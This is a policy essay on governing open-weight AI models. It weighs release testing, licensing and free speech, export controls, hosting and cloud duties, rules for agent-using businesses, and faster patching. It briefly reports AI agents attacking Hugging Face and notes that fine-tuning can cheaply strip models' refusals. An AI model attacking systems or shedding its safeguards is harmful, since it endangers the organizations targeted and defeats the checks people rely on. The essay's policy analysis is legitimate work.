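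Most of the public debate is about when to intervene. A government can act before a developer publishes the weights, control who receives them at release, or regulate the platforms, cloud companies and businesses that handle them afterwards. It can also help likely targets defend themselves.

| Proposal | Does it reach a small modifier? | Main cost to lawful users | Does it need a US–China agreement? |
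| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing or licensing before release | Only by keeping some base models from them | Fewer or later releases | Yes, to cover the strongest open models |
| Staged release | Only by making them wait | Waiting, or applying for early access | No, if developers do it voluntarily |
| Public money for safer open models | Only if they choose those models | None directly, but taxpayers pay | No |
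| Export controls on weights | No, once the weights are public | Loss of foreign models | No, but each country controls only its own developers |
| Duties on hosting platforms | When they upload or download there | Wrongly removed models | For platforms abroad |
| Customer checks by clouds and training services | On rented chips, but not on their own | Paperwork and less privacy | For services abroad |
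| Duties on businesses that use agents | If they run an identifiable business | Testing and supervision | No |
| Faster patching | It protects targets whoever trained the agent | Staff time and interrupted services | No |

### The case for open weights

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the broadest defence of openness. More than 270 companies and organizations had signed it by August 3. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or software to people who use open models. OpenAI also signed, though it earns its money mainly from closed models. Amodei agreed with much of the letter but did not sign it.

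The simplest argument for open models is price. Any company with servers can sell access to one, and Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) explains that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. A business can also pick a small, cheap model for a simple job and keep whatever it builds if it changes supplier.

Open models also help with privacy, because a company can run them on its own machines without sending its data to anyone. Hugging Face benefited from this when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July. Its staff first tried to analyse the break-in with closed models, but that meant sending real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and said publicly that this took hours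 instead of the usual days. Developers of closed models could give trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, but a victim that doesn't already have access can't wait for approval during an attack.

Researchers also need the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research. Much of what is known about damaged safeguards supports this. For example, Guo and colleagues could trace lost refusals only because they could copy internal states from one version of Llama into another.

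For most governments, open weights are also the only realistic way to have an advanced model of their own. An August 2026 article in Just Security argues that most countries can't build one from scratch, and that curbing American open models would push them towards Chinese ones. In June, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model it had built on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Lawfare. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) warns that free Chinese models can create a new dependency, because China gives the weights away and sells the technology around them. Both points are right. Rio can keep its copy of Qwen whatever Alibaba or Beijing decides, but the copy will become outdated, and Rio would need somebody else to build a better one.

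The signatories of Microsoft's letter go further and argue that openness can make AI safer, as it has made software safer, because more people can find and fix flaws. This comparison works for accidental flaws, which users want repaired, but works badly for deliberate misuse, because someone who wants a model without refusals will keep the old copy. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers as defenders, and wants tests to settle the question for each model.

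MacCarthy (2026) points out in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that customers can also remove a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. However, the company that hosts the fine-tuning keeps the altered weights, and it can screen the training data, test the result and shut the model down if those checks missed a problem. MacCarthy concludes that open and closed models should face the same safety reviews.

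### Testing before release

Amodei wants governments to require tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for dangers in hacking and biology and for signs of bad behavior by the model itself. Weaker models from startups and universities would be exempt. MacCarthy would also ban models that fail. The best reason to act before a release is that a government can still prevent it. A worst-case test would also cover what people could do by modifying the model later, whether they rent chips or own them.

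The main difficulty is that Chinese companies make the strongest open models. The United States could keep a dangerous model off its own market, but a Chinese developer could still publish it. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, since it also has an interest in preventing them. MacCarthy would require models to pass the tests before entering the US market. Losing that market would matter less to a company that gives its weights away, though Chinese developers also sell access to their models and would lose American customers.

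Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suspect that such rules would entrench the largest companies. Exempting weaker models would partly address this objection, but a small company with a very capable open model would still face much the same testing bill as OpenAI while earning less from the model. A government could reduce this problem by paying for the tests or running them itself.

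Supporters of testing disagree about what to require. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that required independent tests every six months, with public reports, and allowed the state attorney general to sue companies that didn't comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these requirements. Repeated tests are less useful for an open model because a developer can't withdraw it after a bad result, but the tests could still warn defenders about newly discovered abilities.

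A developer can also release a model in stages. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) divide an AI system into its components and show that a developer can make each one more or less open. A company might publish its code first, then give selected researchers the weights, and finally let everyone download them. Z.AI did something similar when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. The developer still loses control in the final stage, so the extra time is useful only if somebody uses it to find dangers or fix vulnerable systems. Small teams without connections also have to wait longer than the developer's chosen partners.

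The dri.es essay *Responsibility follows control* sets a much higher bar for stopping a release altogether. Under its proposal, a release could be stopped only if safeguards in products and rules about their use couldn't prevent a serious danger in time. This protects developers from having releases stopped because of vague fears, but the strongest evidence of danger often appears only after people have started using a model. A worst-case test before release is the most direct way to get such evidence earlier.

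### Licensing and free speech

A licensing law would require developers to get the government's permission before publishing weights, with the test as a condition. In the United States, this raises a First Amendment question, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish.

It is still unclear whether model weights count as speech, and two older cases about computer code point in different directions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of an encryption program. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

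Legal scholars have extended this disagreement to AI. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for machines. Another article in Lawfare argues that language models have a strong claim to be pure speech because they are models of expressive activity. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

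A separate question is whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that a company makes protected editorial choices when it selects training data and designs guardrails. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that many answers aren't one person's message to another, since even the developer may disagree with them. It accepts that some AI laws could still violate the First Amendment.

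The purpose of a licence would therefore matter. An agency that refused a licence because a model could break into networks would be regulating what the model can do, as in the DVD case. A law that required models to refuse certain political or medical questions would look much more like censorship. Rozenshtein's view seems stronger for the weights themselves, since nobody reads weights to learn what their author thinks, but a court could decide otherwise.

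*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system without waiting for the courts to decide. The Supreme Court required such protections for film licensing in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide quickly and prove that any ban was justified, and a court had to review the ban promptly. An AI agency could follow the same rules if it had enough expert staff to finish its tests on time.

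A licensing law could in theory also cover modified copies. The agency would then have to examine thousands of fine-tuned models, most of them harmless, while anyone who meant to break the law could avoid review by not applying. Licensing only the most capable base models would be more practical, but small developers could then modify the approved models without a license.

### Paying for safer open models

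Some proposals aim to increase the number of American open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, proposes that the government promise developers tens of billions of dollars for open models, payable only when they deliver models that meet set standards of performance and safety. Government agencies would also favour secure American open models where they need to customize a model or run it themselves. The makers of closed models could sell other US companies the right to train on those models' outputs.

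Hedlin argues that having leading open models would also help the United States negotiate with China. Without them, a proposal for joint limits could look like an attempt to cripple Chinese companies. If both countries had strong open models, their governments would be giving up something comparable.

The Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, proposes that Congress exempt the leading AI developers from parts of antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, the developers would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The exemption would not give a developer immunity if someone used its open model to cause harm.

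Both plans depend on the safety standard. Developers don't yet know how to make an open model that reliably keeps its safeguards when someone modifies it. If the government paid for models that refuse harmful requests as released, a modifier could remove that protection for a few dollars. The money would be better spent on models that stay safe after a well-funded attempt to make them dangerous, even if they were less capable. A release schedule would also put evaluators under pressure to approve a model by its deadline.

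For small developers who modify open models, these plans would only offer a better model to start from. That would still help, because most of them do not want to cause harm and would benefit from safeguards that survive ordinary training, but a criminal could keep using a Chinese model.

### Export controls

On June 12, 2026, the United States applied export controls to AI models for the first time. The Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, including those inside the United States, access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

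The next day, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. The US government lifted its controls almost three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) concludes that such a restriction is hard to sustain when similar abilities are available elsewhere. This slightly overstates the case, because GLM-5.2 was clearly weaker at hacking than the best American models, and the new safeguards may have been what the government wanted. The episode does show that such controls can hurt lawful users, since customers lost access to models they were paying for while anyone running a downloaded model could carry on.

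Once an open model is published, the government can't turn to a company to switch it off, as it can with a closed model. US export rules also generally don't apply to information that anyone can already obtain. The Biden administration's export rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some closed models but left out open ones. An article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would let some through and do nothing about misuse inside the country. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) similarly recommends that the government drop export controls that miss their targets.

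Export controls can work better before a model is published, and China may soon try this. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on October 16. The controls would cover models that companies deploy abroad, but not access to models through an online service. Six days later, an account affiliated with Chinese state television reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). China can therefore require registration and still allow open releases.

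Beijing could do more than Washington to limit new open models because it has authority over the companies that make most of the best ones. It could act without an agreement with the United States. If it did, a firm like the one in Dublin could keep its existing copy of Qwen but might never get the next version.

The US government has threatened Chinese developers with sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can supply to listed organizations. By mid-October, it had not listed any of the Chinese open-model companies over the alleged copying of US models (Zhou, 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). A listing could make it harder for Moonshot to get chips, but it wouldn't remove the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded.

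Amodei prefers controls on the chips and chipmaking equipment that China needs to train its next models. On November 16 the US government extended its controls to remote computing. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran and some other countries must now identify the end users. The rule could slow the training of large base models, which takes thousands of chips. It will hardly affect small groups that modify existing models, because they need only eight chips for at most two days.

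Amodei also wants a crackdown on companies that use the outputs of closed models to train their own on an industrial scale. The signatories of Microsoft's letter accept action against unlawful copying but want to protect the technique itself, which developers also use for ordinary improvements and testing. The difference matters to small teams because a broad law against training on another model's outputs could also prohibit projects like SERA, which was trained on the outputs of an open-weight model.

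### Hosting platforms

MacCarthy thinks governments can ban a model even after it has been published, by enforcing the ban through the companies that store and run models. Most people get open models from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on a large cloud company's servers, and US law can reach both. People who wanted a banned model would have to look for it where stolen credit cards are sold. Critics usually reply that copies spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only people who obey the law. MacCarthy answers that gun laws and laws against child abuse images don't stop every offender either, and governments still find them worthwhile.

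Which side is right depends partly on the model's size. Downloading Kimi K3, at about 2.8 terabytes, would take more than two and a half days on a 100-megabit-per-second connection, and almost all its users need a cloud company's chips. A criminal group could still find a careless provider abroad, but it would have fewer choices. A model with nine billion parameters is much harder to control, because people can copy it in minutes and run it on a good desktop computer.

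Platforms would also need a way to recognize banned models. They could compare files with a list of known ones, but even a little fine-tuning changes the file. Testing whether uploaded models refuse requests would catch many altered models, but it would also flag old or tiny models with no dangerous abilities and versions made for fiction or safety research. A narrower duty would cover only versions of base models that a government had already found dangerous, but uploaders who hid where their model came from would often escape it.

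Even an imperfect rule would make altered models harder to find for people with little skill or patience. It would do little against someone who can remove a model's safeguards at home. Other countries would also have to cooperate, since a platform abroad could host whatever Hugging Face removed.

### Clouds and training services

Cloud companies could check who rents their chips, as banks check who opens an account. In 2024 the US government proposed requiring them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models, but the rule never took effect. Identity checks would discourage some misuse and help investigators afterwards, but they wouldn't show whether a customer was training an agent to fix software or to attack it.

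Larger orders for computing power are easier to spot, but a rule based on order size would miss the removal of safeguards, which takes very little computing. Requiring detailed reports on small orders would burden students and ordinary businesses and give the authorities far more reports than they could read.

Companies that run the training for their customers can see much more. A service such as Tinker processes the training data and produces the new weights, so it could screen the data for harmful material and test the finished model. Truth on the Market argues that companies providing access to models are often in the best position to prevent misuse. But strict screening can also block harmless data. Jesson found that OpenAI's service rejected ordinary benchmark data. Customers can also avoid the checks by renting bare chips, and people who own their chips don't need either kind of company.

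A reasonable rule might therefore place few requirements on companies that only rent out chips and more on those that handle the training. Training services could offer a free safety test of every finished model, which would also warn honest customers if training had accidentally weakened the model's safeguards.

### Businesses that use agents

The dri.es essay would assign each duty to whoever controls the relevant decision. A developer controls what goes into pre-training, while the business that uses an agent decides whether it can send payments, delete files or contact customers. That business can limit the agent's permissions, log what it does and require a person to approve risky actions. These measures work whether the agent came from a closed model, a downloaded one or a training run at home.

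A government could also require businesses to test modified agents before giving them access to important systems. The tests would have to cover tool use as well as chat. The cost would be modest for many small firms, since a small number of safety examples can repair a damaged chat model, though agents may need more work.

These duties are aimed at accidents by companies that can pay for the damage, but they do nothing about a criminal who builds an agent for personal use. Each country can introduce them without waiting for others.

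### Using the months before open models catch up

Governments and companies can also use the time before open models catch up with closed ones to fix weaknesses. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel argue in Transformer that better model safeguards have to go together with preparation in the rest of society. In cybersecurity, Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak already give selected security firms and researchers early access to strong models so that they can find bugs in widely used software. In July, the Linux kernel project disclosed 442 flaws in three days, and Uren reports that researchers probably found them with AI.

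Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until people install the repair. Suppose owners of vulnerable machines fix half of the remaining ones every h months, and open models reach today's closed ones after m months. The share still vulnerable at that point is

2^(−m/h).

If owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every six months, 63% are still vulnerable after four months and 45% after seven. If they patch half every two months, only 25% are vulnerable after four months. In this example, faster patching helps more than delaying open models by another three months, from four to seven. Real systems vary widely, and some hospital and factory equipment never gets an update.

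Attackers can use a published security patch to find the flaw it fixes, and open models such as GLM-5.3 are getting better at turning that information into an attack. Software makers therefore need to get patches onto users' machines soon after publishing them, preferably by installing them automatically. This takes staff time and sometimes breaks working systems, but it requires no agreement with China and protects people from attackers who use open models, closed models or no AI.

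Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case, as the US vaccine programme during the Covid pandemic showed. A lead of a few months is enough for defenders to repair a lot of software, but not to develop, test and distribute a vaccine. Governments therefore have a stronger case for stopping a model's release over biological risks than over hacking, and more reason to seek an agreement with China on biological risks first.
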